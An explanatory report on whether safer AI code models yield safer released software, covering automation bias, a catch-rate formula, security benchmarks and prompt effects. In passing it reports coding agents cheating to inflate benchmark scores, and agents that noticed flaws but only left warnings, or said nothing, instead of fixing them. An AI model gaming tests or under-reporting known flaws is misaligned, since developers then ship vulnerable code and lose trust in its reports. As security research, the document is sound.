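# Whether Safer Code Models Lead to Safer Deployed Software

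## How a model's code becomes deployed software

Developers increasingly have AI language models write code, and that code sometimes contains *vulnerabilities*, which are flaws that an attacker can use to read, change or disrupt something they should not. Security engineers classify the underlying mistakes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of software weakness types. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program inserts a visitor's text into a database command, letting a visitor who types the right characters run their own commands.

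Researchers measure how secure a model's code is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks, usually run with no developer present. In practice, someone asks the model for a feature, accepts or changes the code, tests it, shows it to a colleague and puts it on a server. A vulnerability can be introduced or removed at any of these steps, so a model that scores better may or may not lead to safer software. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how AI systems in general behave in real use, and understanding the risk requires looking at how different people use them.

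A *code assistant* is a tool that uses a language model to suggest or write code while a developer stays in charge of each step. A *coding agent* works with less direction as it reads a repository (a project's store of code), edits files and runs commands over many steps. The difference matters here mainly because it changes how much of the code a person reads. In *vibe coding*, where someone has an AI write software from plain-language requests, that person may read little or none of the code.

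### One login form, from request to release

The security of generated code depends heavily on how someone words the request. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had five coding assistants build a small web application with registration, login and dashboard pages. The plainest prompt asked for a "clean user authentication system set up quickly" and did not mention security. The resulting code consistently lacked proper session management, robust password handling and defences against brute-force attacks, in which a machine guesses one password after another. Adding the word "secure" to the prompt did not fix this. Pasting in guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, helped considerably, and protection was most complete when each model audited its own first answer against those guidelines and filled the gaps. The study also barred the software layer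 that usually builds database commands safely, which makes its test harsher than normal work for SQL injection but has little effect on whether a login page limits wrong guesses.

The code itself can also have security gaps. *Secure coding for web applications* (2025) includes a short login function that reads a username from the form, looks it up in the database and, if the name exists, marks the visitor as logged in without checking a password. A developer who tried it with their own account would see it work. Most gaps in a login form are less obvious. The checklist in *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code* (2025) covers a lockout after too many failed attempts, a fresh session ID after login (so that an attacker cannot plant one beforehand) and flags that stop the session cookie from being sent over unencrypted connections or read by scripts in the page. It rates the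 lockout risk as very high and the cookie risks as extreme. Security people would call the absence of any of these safeguards a *missing protection*.

The developer now accepts the code, edits it or throws it away. Edits can make the code safer or less safe. A developer may add the lockout, or may remove it because it kept triggering while they tested the page. With an agent, the developer may not approve each line and may have only a log of what the agent did. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked such logs from an agent that operates a computer and missed small errors that mattered. A redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but barely changed their accuracy. Such confidence comes close to *overtrust*, which means relying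 on a tool, or believing its code secure, more than its performance warrants. Several experiments have measured overtrust among developers directly.

Ordinary tests check whether the right password lets a user in, but they may not check whether the software blocks repeated wrong guesses. Singh and colleagues tested this by running a list of passwords against the login page. They also replayed a stolen session cookie to see whether the dashboard opened. *Static analysis*, which automatically inspects source code for known insecure patterns without running it, takes less effort. It works well for SQL injection, since the mistake leaves a recognisable pattern in the code. But Egli and Balebako (2026) point out in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* that static analysis cannot account for context or for behaviour that appears only when the program runs. Liu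 and Gao (2026) add in *Trusting the Tool* that analysers miss many real bugs, and that their false alarms are a main reason developers ignore them.

In many teams, the change then becomes a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes that a colleague reviews before the team merges it into the project. In the experiment in *Less is More* (2022), developers told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than developers who were not. One participant explained: "I was optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

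Finally, deployment puts the code on a server that strangers can reach. This step can remove a vulnerability or add one. A gateway in front of the server may limit login attempts even if the code does not. But if the server accepts unencrypted connections, anyone along the network route can read passwords sent over them.

### A formula for what ships

A rough formula ties these steps together:

**vulnerable changes released = n × w × (1 − c)**

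Here n is the number of changes, w is the share of them that are vulnerable as first written, and c is the *catch rate*, the share of vulnerable changes that a developer, reviewer or tool stops before release. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, uses nearly the same expression for errors in any AI-drafted work, where the share of drafts that go out with an error is the error rate times the chance that checking misses it.

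Suppose a team makes 100 changes in some period. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | n | w | c | Vulnerable changes released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20 |
| A new model halves w | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Trust rises and people check less | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 16 |
| The team also produces 25% more code | 125 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 |

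The model would look twice as good on a benchmark, but the team would release exactly as many vulnerable changes as before. The harm from lost checking is limited, though. If n stays at 100, a team that stops checking altogether still releases only 20 vulnerable changes, no more than it started with. The limit depends on how good the checking was. A team that used to catch half of its vulnerable changes can at most double the number it releases by no longer checking, while a team that caught nine in ten can release ten times as many.

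The formula is crude. It counts a trivial flaw and a catastrophic one alike, and it ignores flaws that people add after the model has done its part. It also hides a comparison, because a model's code often takes the place of code that a person would otherwise have written. Splitting the total brings the comparison out:

**released = n(model) × w(model) × (1 − c(model)) + n(human) × w(human) × (1 − c(human))**

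In another invented example, the catch rate is 0.50 for all code. The model writes 20 of 100 changes, with w at 0.40, and the developers write the other 80, with w at 0.20. The team releases 12 vulnerable changes, 4 from the model and 8 from the developers. It then switches to a better model, with w at 0.30, and has it write 80 of the 100 changes. The number of vulnerable changes released rises to 14, because the new model's w is still higher than the developers'. If the developers' w had been 0.50, the same switch would have cut the number from 24 to 17.

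Nobody can yet say with much confidence which of these cases is more realistic. Egli and Balebako found no standard method for comparing human and model code, and the comparisons they reviewed contradict one another. Some were also weakly designed, including one in which a single person had written all of the human code.

### Why the catch rate might fall

The third row of the table is based on the assumption that people check less when the model gets better. The main reason to expect this is *automation bias*, which Bengio and colleagues define as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, as when a developer accepts a login function with no password check. It also produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a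 reviewer skims that function because the scanner raised no warning.

In the classic demonstration, an aviation study reported for NASA in *Automation*, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it stayed silent on six events and gave wrong directions on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, even though they knew that their instruments were always right and the aid was not. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for students without the aid. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was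 right 94% of the time. People can rely too much on a tool they underrate, so asking developers whether they trust an assistant may not reveal how much they depend on it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) found the same pattern among 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it 49% of the time with no alerts and 8% of the time with correct ones. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous prescription but flagged a safe drug, they missed it 78% of the time. Training and experience only partly protect people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which very experienced radiologists' accuracy in rating mammograms fell from 82% to 46% when they were given wrong suggestions.

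These experiments show that people rely on an aid, but whether c falls as w falls depends on whether they rely more on a better one. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) tested this with 181 professional recruiters who judged job applicants with AI help of varying quality, and who knew which quality they had. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse one. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect when 2,784 people checked figures that supposedly came from an AI. Participants who first saw three correct suggestions later caught about as many errors as those who first saw three wrong ones, though three suggestions may be too few to change anyone's mind. Participants who already viewed AI more favourably let more errors through.

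The catch rate can also fall without anyone overtrusting the model. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. A worker who weighs the time spent checking against the time later lost to an escaped error will check until errors escape at a fixed rate. That rate is κ divided by the extra minutes lost when an error escapes instead of being caught and repaired. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and an escaped error loses 600, the rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. This worker catches about 92% of the errors of a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 58% of the errors of a model that is wrong 2% of the time. In both cases 0.85% of the work goes out wrong. The better model saves about eight minutes of checking but adds no safety until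 its own error rate drops below 0.85%.

The escape rate is exactly constant because of the assumed search curve, and Lijo shows that it drifts under other curves. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every fall in c as a lapse. Under the same assumptions, a worker who overtrusts the 10% model, believing that it errs a tenth as often as it does, lets ten times as many errors through.

People also miss a larger share of what they look for as it becomes rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed data on students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. The students knew the proportion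 in advance, so misplaced trust does not explain the misses. Code reviewers who rarely see a vulnerable change may be in a similar position, though reviewing code is a very different task from sorting images of cells.

Replacing the human reviewer with a model does not obviously solve the problem. Lijo had an AI reviewer check drafts of financial briefs and told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. The reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Liu and Gao gave models code to audit together with notes from static analysis, some of them false. Notes that falsely listed a missing safety check as present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms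 never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models checked the code themselves.

### Easy flaws and hard ones

So far c has been a single number, which assumes that every vulnerable change is equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 changes are vulnerable, 20 with flaws that are easy to see and 20 with flaws that are hard to see. Reviewers catch all of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, so 20 ship. A new model then stops making the easy mistakes but still makes the hard ones. Its w is half what it was, so it scores better on any benchmark that counts both kinds equally, but 20 vulnerable changes still ship. The measured catch rate drops from 0.50 to zero even though reviewers work as carefully as before. If the new model had removed the hard flaws instead, w would also have halved, and no vulnerable changes would have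 shipped.

Reviewers tend to catch flaws that are visible in the code more often than flaws that require them to understand what the software is supposed to do. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change without telling them that the study was about security. Some saw a change with a textbook SQL injection flaw. Others saw one that accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative value. Both flaws come from failing to check input, but reviewers found the SQL injection much more readily because the attack was visible in the code. Sixty participants could not find their flaw even after the researchers told them there was one. Beck and colleagues found a similar gap outside programming, where people caught 82% of errors that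 amounted to a mistyped figure and 31% of those that required them to understand the rules of the task.

In the login form, a database command built from raw user input is easy to catch. The missing lockout is probably hard to catch, since no line of code looks wrong. Extra checks help less than they appear to when they catch the same easy flaws. Three checks that each stop half of all vulnerable changes would together stop 87.5% if their misses were independent, but only 50% if they all stop the same half.

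### Which term the evidence measures

Benchmarks estimate w for model-written code before anyone has reviewed or edited it. Experiments that give developers an assistant and inspect the code they submit measure w mixed with the effect of whatever the developers caught or added. Usage logs show n and the *acceptance rate*, the share of a model's suggestions or changes that the developer takes, but acceptance alone does not show whether the code was vulnerable. Review studies measure c for the flaws that the researchers chose to plant, and the easy and hard cases show how much that choice can matter. Records of released code come closest to measuring what people care about, the product n × w × (1 − c). But they contain only the flaws that someone has found, and a change in the total does not by itself show whether the model, the reviewers or the amount of code was responsible.

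## What security benchmarks say about newer models

Benchmarks measure w, the share of a model's changes that are vulnerable before anyone checks them, in two main ways. Some have the model fill a gap in a function, then run a static analyser on the code it adds. Others have the model write a complete program, then run the program and test it with both normal use and attacks. When a benchmark tests both functionality and security, the *secure-pass rate* is the share of tasks on which the code works and passes the security tests.

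Static analysis and tests with real exploits currently support different conclusions about whether newer models write safer code. Veracode, which sells code scanning, uses static analysis in its press release *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) to argue that the security of AI-written code has stalled. In tests with real exploits, newer models do better than older ones but still do badly on hard tasks.

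### One calculator, two kinds of test

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. One task is a small calculator. A visitor sends an expression such as "1 + 2*3" and the server should reply "7", or return an error if the input makes no sense. The plain version of the prompt does not mention security. Qwen2.5 72B, a model from Alibaba, solved the task in 26 lines by passing the visitor's text to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code.

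The functional tests send arithmetic problems and check the answers. `eval` does arithmetic correctly, so the calculator passes. The exploit then sends a line of Python that runs the system command `whoami`, which prints the name of the current user. The server returned "root", the name of the account with full control of the system. Some variants of the attack create a file called danger.txt and look for it on the server, in case the reply doesn't show the result. Another test sends `10**10**10`, a number with about ten billion digits, to see whether the calculator freezes.

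A static analyser would trace the visitor's text through the code to the `eval` call without running the calculator. Any analyser with a rule against untrusted text reaching that function should catch this flaw. When the prompt listed the likely vulnerabilities, the same model wrote a longer version that parses the expression and allows only basic arithmetic, which rules out both attacks. If that version had also allowed powers, `10**10**10` could still freeze the server, but an analyser looking for `eval` would flag nothing. Tests that run exploits, by contrast, reveal only the flaws that somebody thought to try, so a program that passes them may still be vulnerable.

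Vero and colleagues compared exploits with static analysis by running Snyk Code, a commercial static analyser, on 237 working programs by OpenAI's o1. Snyk missed 64 programs that the exploits had compromised. It also flagged 25 that the exploits had not compromised. Of these, 16 were false alarms, two concerned rate limits, which are often handled outside the application, and seven had real vulnerabilities. The exploits did much better in this comparison, but the researchers had used Snyk while designing them, so they had already had a chance to cover much of what it finds.

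### Writing new code and repairing old code

BaxBench combines 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks. In early 2025, 62% of o1's programs worked, the highest share of the 11 models tested, but only 31% both worked and withstood the benchmark's exploits. o3-mini had the highest share that did both, at 37%. Across all 11 models, exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs.

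In *MACGEN*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same BaxBench tasks to later models with a plain prompt. GPT-4o had a secure-pass rate of 21.2%, GPT-5.1 had 35.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 had 42.4%. The two OpenAI models are the most useful to compare because each wrote working programs for about 45% of the tasks. Of GPT-5.1's working programs, 79% withstood the exploits, compared with 46% of GPT-4o's. A general improvement in programming would not explain this difference. However, BaxBench has been public since early 2025, so later models may have trained on it or on similar tasks.

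The security company Endor Labs runs another benchmark of coding agents. *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported that the share of secure solutions from the coding tool Cursor rose from 7.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.9% with Opus 4.7, while working solutions rose from 84.4% to 91.1%. The exact figures may be unreliable, since Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* later found that scoring problems and cheating by agents had inflated some results on this benchmark.

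*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is a harder test. It removes the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asks agents to rewrite it from a specification that describes what the code should do but never mentions security. Each vulnerability yields three tasks, one each for rewriting a function or a few functions (a median of 94 lines), whole files (480 lines) and a larger part of the repository (2,480 lines). Hidden tests then check whether the code works and whether the original attack succeeds.

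| Model | Works | Passes security tests | Both | Both, function | Both, file | Both, repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 25.8% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 17.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 19.3% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 15.3% | 16.0% |
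| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 18.2% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 19.3% |

Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often but secure code least often, so being good at writing working code does not guarantee that a model writes secure code. Larger tasks made every model's code fail more often, but did not consistently make it less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol did much better when it rebuilt part of a repository than when it filled in a function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function steers an agent towards the original vulnerable design, while an agent with more freedom can choose a safer one. They say that every model's secure-pass rate stayed flat or rose with task size, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, apparently because more of its larger programs did not work.

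The type of flaw mattered more than the size of the task. In one task, six agents rebuilt a service that runs a system command to attach a disk. Four passed the command's arguments as a list, which is safe. The other two joined them into a single line for the system to interpret, so an attacker could add another command. In another task, the agents rewrote a function that fetches whatever a web address points to. GPT-5.6-Sol's version would read any file on the server, including the list of user accounts. The specification did not say which files were off limits, and none of the six models added a limit.

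Across the benchmark, the secure-pass rate varied widely by type of flaw. Pooled over all six models, it was 34.3% for memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, which a careful programmer prevents by adding a check while writing the loop. It was 2.4% for flaws that let an attacker make the server fetch something it should refuse, and 0.7% for code that reveals data it should withhold. Many flaws in these last two groups are missing protections, which reviewers probably also find hard to catch.

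Wu and colleagues picked only places where a real project had already contained a vulnerability, and they favoured those with long, complicated fixes, so a score of 25% does not mean that three quarters of everyday AI-written code is vulnerable. The original code would score zero by construction, so the benchmark shows that models often repeat known mistakes, but not whether they make more mistakes than people do. Models sometimes reproduced the original code from memory with the vulnerability intact, and Claude Fable 5 did so most often. Some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model helped write the tests and came third.

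*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests a different skill, repairing flaws. It plants vulnerabilities in open-source projects and asks agents to audit and fix them. The instructions describe the system and what an attacker might do, but not the weakness, its location or the number of places to fix. A repair counts only if it blocks the exploits and the software still works. Across 250 tasks and 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest single-attempt score, 67.1%, and solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Three other models scored between 64% and 66% on a single attempt.

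Two models have scores on both tests. Qwen3.8-Max repaired 45.4% of the flawed projects but wrote working and secure code on only 22.0% of Wu and colleagues' tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 42.0% and 21.3%. The comparison is rough because the tasks and agent software differ, but an obvious explanation is that a request for an audit, unlike a request for a feature, directs the model's attention to security. In the formula for what ships, a good repair score is better evidence about c than about w, because an auditing agent can serve as one more check before release.

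### Why Veracode's average has stayed flat

Veracode's tasks are much smaller. In one, the model gets a short Python function with a comment saying to fetch a user's record by ID. If the model pastes the ID into the database command instead of passing it separately, the code is open to SQL injection. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, Veracode's account of its method, describes 80 such tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses. Veracode checks that the code compiles and then runs its own scanner on it. It does not test whether the code works, so its pass rates measure only security.

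In July 2026, Veracode reported an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models tested in four rounds, up from 55% a year earlier. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the summer set, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode has a commercial interest in the finding and recommends several of its products in its press release, but the design of the tasks explains much of the result.

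Half of the tasks may give the model too little information to choose correctly. They test for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and log injection, in which an attacker's text corrupts a log file. To avoid these weaknesses, a model must know which variables hold text from outsiders. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* acknowledges that models cannot tell this from a single function. It also explains that Veracode left out a weakness involving file paths because a model could not know which paths an application allows. The same objection seems to apply to cross-site scripting and log injection.

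Models score higher on weaknesses where the secure choice is right whatever the input contains. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives average pass rates of 83% for SQL injection and 87% for cryptography, which are of this kind, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection, which are not. Each weakness has the same number of tasks, yet the four rates average about 49%, so the 56% headline figure presumably covers a different set of models or weights them differently. A model that started at these rates and improved to 100% on SQL injection and cryptography would still score only about 57% overall.

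To do better on the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, a model has to clean variables without knowing whether they need it. GPT-5.5's overall score of 68% implies that it passed at least 36% of those tasks, even if it passed all the others. Cleaning a variable when in doubt is sensible, but it can garble text that another part of the program has already cleaned, and Veracode's scanner would not detect that damage.

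The average score also depends on which models are tested. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49%, according to Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in summer 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Yet the published scores imply that the 11 summer models averaged between 54% and 58%, because so many remained in the low fifties. Such an average is a poor guide to the results a developer would get from one of the leading models. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) also reports that the best score fell from 72% to 68%, but that is a difference of about three tasks out of 80.

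The prompts are similar in that Veracode, Wu and colleagues and the plain version of BaxBench all leave security out of the request. But when a model writes a whole backend, it is clear which text comes from visitors, because the model also writes the code that receives it. The scanner probably accounts for less of the disagreement, since Veracode chose weaknesses that it believes its scanner detects accurately. Still, a scanner can flag a risky pattern that no attacker could reach in the finished program, while a test that runs exploits counts only those that succeed.

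Both results can be true because leading models have become better at avoiding common flaws when they write a complete program, while Veracode's average mostly measures something else. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) goes too far in saying that these models "still can't write secure code". It counts GPT-5.1 among the models with no meaningful gain, yet 79% of that model's working BaxBench programs withstood the exploits. Its advice to check the code before release is much better supported, because no model often passed both sets of tests in Wu and colleagues' benchmark.

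### Making models write safer code

Veracode attributes the problem partly to training. Models learn from public code that contains both secure and insecure ways of doing the same thing, and companies then reward them mainly for code that works. Researchers have tried to correct this by training models further on security, changing the rewards, and having several models check one another.

SVEN, which Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev published in 2023, is an early example of security fine-tuning. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers that steers the model towards secure code when placed before the prompt. With SVEN, the share of secure completions from a 2.7-billion-parameter model rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. This score measures only the security of short completions, so it is closer to Veracode's measure than to BaxBench's.

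More recent work trains models that reason before they answer. *SecPI* (2026) aimed to train such models to consider security without a reminder. The models did very poorly on BaxBench, possibly because of its unusual format, so *SecPI* first trained them on 6,776 tasks in the same format and used the results as the baseline for its security training. Otherwise, a model that had only learned the format could have appeared to have learned security.

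In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If the reward depends only on functional tests, it doesn't encourage safeguards that those tests don't check. Wu and colleagues suspect this is why current agents avoid flaws mainly as a side effect of writing tidy code. Rewarding security alone would be worse, because an empty program passes every security test. The obvious remedy is to reward only programs that pass both functional and security tests, which is also how Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues score repairs, although the model still learns to resist only the attacks in the tests.

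Multi-agent checking needs no training. In Yu and colleagues' system, MACGEN, one copy of a model plans the program, a second looks for likely weaknesses and writes security guidelines, a third writes the code, and a fourth reviews it. Each copy receives only the documents it needs, so that a long shared conversation does not blur their roles. The table converts their BaxBench results to counts out of 392 programs.

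| Model and method | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 179 | 83 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, MACGEN | 195 | 122 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1, plain prompt | 177 | 140 | 37 |
| GPT-5.1, MACGEN | 245 | 202 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, plain prompt | 228 | 166 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, MACGEN | 311 | 240 | 71 |

The secure-pass rate rose by 10 points for GPT-4o, 16 for GPT-5.1 and 19 for Claude Sonnet 5, but most of the gain for the two newer models came from getting more programs to work. The number of working but vulnerable programs rose slightly, and a developer might release these without noticing anything wrong.

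Other methods make code safer but leave less of it working. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a run on 28 BaxBench tasks in which a model received a set of security requirements. The number of working programs fell from 26 to 21, and the number that were also secure rose only from 17 to 18. The number of working but vulnerable programs fell from nine to three, which may matter more than the small change in the secure-pass rate if the developer notices and fixes the five extra failures. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that having a model analyse the risks before it writes any code also improves security on BaxBench, with a modest loss of working code.

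MACGEN's planning and review steps seem to limit this drop in working programs. On a set of 119 shorter tasks, adding only the security adviser to GPT-4o cut the share of working programs from 80.7% to 74.0%, while the full system lowered it only to 79.8%. With these extra steps, running 25 of the tasks cost $0.91 in total and took an average of 28 seconds per task.

### What a benchmark holds fixed

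BaxBench specifies which framework and software packages the model must use, but a developer can choose a framework that already includes some of the protections. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had two coding agents build the same web application and ran 33 exploit tests on the results. They concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework. Vero and colleagues also found that o1's working programs contained more vulnerabilities when they used less popular frameworks.

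The benchmarks usually count a broken program as a failure, whereas a developer will ask for a fix, and the code that finally works may be safer or less safe than the first attempt. Developers also don't have the hidden exploit tests. Claude Opus 5.5's 79.2% over four attempts counts a repair as a success if any of the four passes those tests, but a developer would not know which attempt to keep.

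Wu and colleagues switched off the agents' interactive tools, so the agents could not ask questions. In normal use, an agent rebuilding the function that reads files could ask the developer which files the function should refuse to open. The developer might know, or might realise for the first time that the program needs such a rule.

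## What changes when the prompt or the existing code changes

A benchmark fixes the wording of the request and the code already in the project, but in practice the developer supplies both. Several experiments keep the task the same and vary either the wording or the existing code. They measure the effect on w, the share of code changes that are vulnerable as first written. They have no human participants, so they don't measure whether a developer would catch the flaws.

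### The same task next to secure or insecure code

Wu and colleagues suspected that the code around a missing function steers an agent towards the original vulnerable design. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea by giving agents the same task in copies of a repository that differed only in how secure the related code was.

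In one task, taken from the smart card toolkit OpenSC, the agent has to complete a function that builds the path for a new file on the card by adding a two-byte file ID to the parent folder's path. The path is stored in a fixed amount of memory, so if the parent's path already fills it, the extra bytes are written past the end. Another file in the project does the same job for a different make of card. The code in that file checks the path's length first in the secure copy of the repository, but not in the insecure copy. In the two runs that Sun and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.6-Sol found that file and reused its logic, and it included the length check only when that file had it. The version without the check crashed when the researchers gave it an input known to trigger the flaw.

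The experiment used 20 such tasks from five C and C++ projects. Each of five models attempted every task five times in each copy of the repository. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and the known attack no longer worked. Every model succeeded less often in the insecure copy, by an average of 35.4 percentage points (the paper writes this with a percent sign). GPT-5.6-Sol had the largest gap, succeeding in 91% of attempts in the secure copy and 42% in the insecure copy.

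Sun and colleagues also ran 96 tasks in which three of the models built a web backend from scratch, with up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders. The new application did not depend on these, so the researchers could also test each model without them. Insecure neighbours lowered the secure-pass rate by an average of 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 9.0 points from secure neighbours, although nobody had told it to read them.

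The gap between secure and insecure surrounding code was only 7.8 points for backends, smaller than for C and C++. Sun and colleagues suggest that the C and C++ gap was larger because agents had to read the surrounding code to finish those tasks. Agents also seem to copy specific patterns rather than a general level of care. Flaws in the neighbouring code had a small and inconsistent effect when they were of types that could not occur in the new application.

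The 35.4-point gap would be smaller in most projects. The researchers edited the related code to make it consistently secure or consistently insecure, while a real project usually contains a mixture. They also chose tasks where there was similar code to copy, and only 253 of the 804 known flaws they checked had a close enough match elsewhere in the project.

Still, the result means that w depends partly on the repository. A flaw that a team releases today can become an example that an agent copies next month, which would raise w for later changes. Sun and colleagues raise this concern but tested only a single step of the process. Fixing an old flaw should likewise lower w for later changes, because it replaces a bad example with a good one.

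### Flaws that the model can recognise

Models can often spot the flaws they have just written. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ code from three of the models and asked each model whether its own code contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. In a separate copy of each conversation, they asked why the model had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the model answered that it had followed other code, which had a similar flaw. A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, but this one fits the main experiment, where changing the other code changed the result.

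In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found much the same with older models, which recognised 70 of 89 flaws in their own code. Blain and Noiseux run the security company whose tool found the flaws, but the tool also produced a specific input that would trigger each one.

A likely explanation is that a request for a review or an audit directs the model's attention to flaws. A model writing a new function has to make it work and fit the project. Copying nearby code is usually a good way to do both, because it gets the names, error handling and choice of library right. Nothing in the request indicates that the model should add the length check missing from the nearby code. Training that rewards code for passing functional tests would strengthen this habit of copying, because copied code tends to pass.

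This does not explain the cases where a model identifies the risk while still working. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes models that added an unprompted comment calling their code "HIGHLY insecure in a real application".

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found that agents acknowledged the risk in 90 of 434 runs that produced a known flaw. In those runs, they often left a warning or recommendation that a vibe coder may never read, instead of fixing the flaw. Most agents do not leave a warning at all. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the flaw in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable code and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

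A separate review after the code is finished could use the models' ability to recognize vulnerable code. How well it works would also depend on the rate of false alarms, which Sun and colleagues' figure does not cover because they asked only about vulnerable code.

### Adding a paragraph about security

Developers can also ask for security at the start. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had Claude Code build six web applications twice, including a blog, a shop and a file upload service. One prompt described the features without mentioning security, and the other added a section asking for measures such as access checks on every request, salted password hashes, upload limits, and no passwords or keys in the code.

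After scanning the applications and testing them by hand, Andročec confirmed 51 security problems in the plain versions and 24 in the others. All 13 problems rated high or critical were in the plain versions. In one of them, an attacker could forge a login token for any user because the signing key was written into the code.

The study is small, with one attempt at each version. The added section covered the same types of weakness that the applications were designed to test, so the result mainly shows that Claude Code can follow a suitable checklist. A developer's own checklist might leave out a relevant weakness.

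*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) describes a later, much larger experiment. Andročec wrote 100 specifications and gave each to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with and without the same paragraph of security instructions. The paragraph asked for safe database commands, strong password hashing, input checks, access control, secure session cookies and several other measures. Automated scanners then examined the 400 resulting applications.

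| Measure | Plain prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All scanner findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity warnings about installed packages | 198 | 344 |
| Packages per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The paragraph reduced findings by about 35% after adjusting for tool, programming language and application complexity. Much of the improvement was in basic settings, such as cookie options and error messages that reveal too much. The reduction was about 40% for simpler applications and 26% to 30% for more complex ones, perhaps because these settings account for a smaller share of the possible problems in a complex application.

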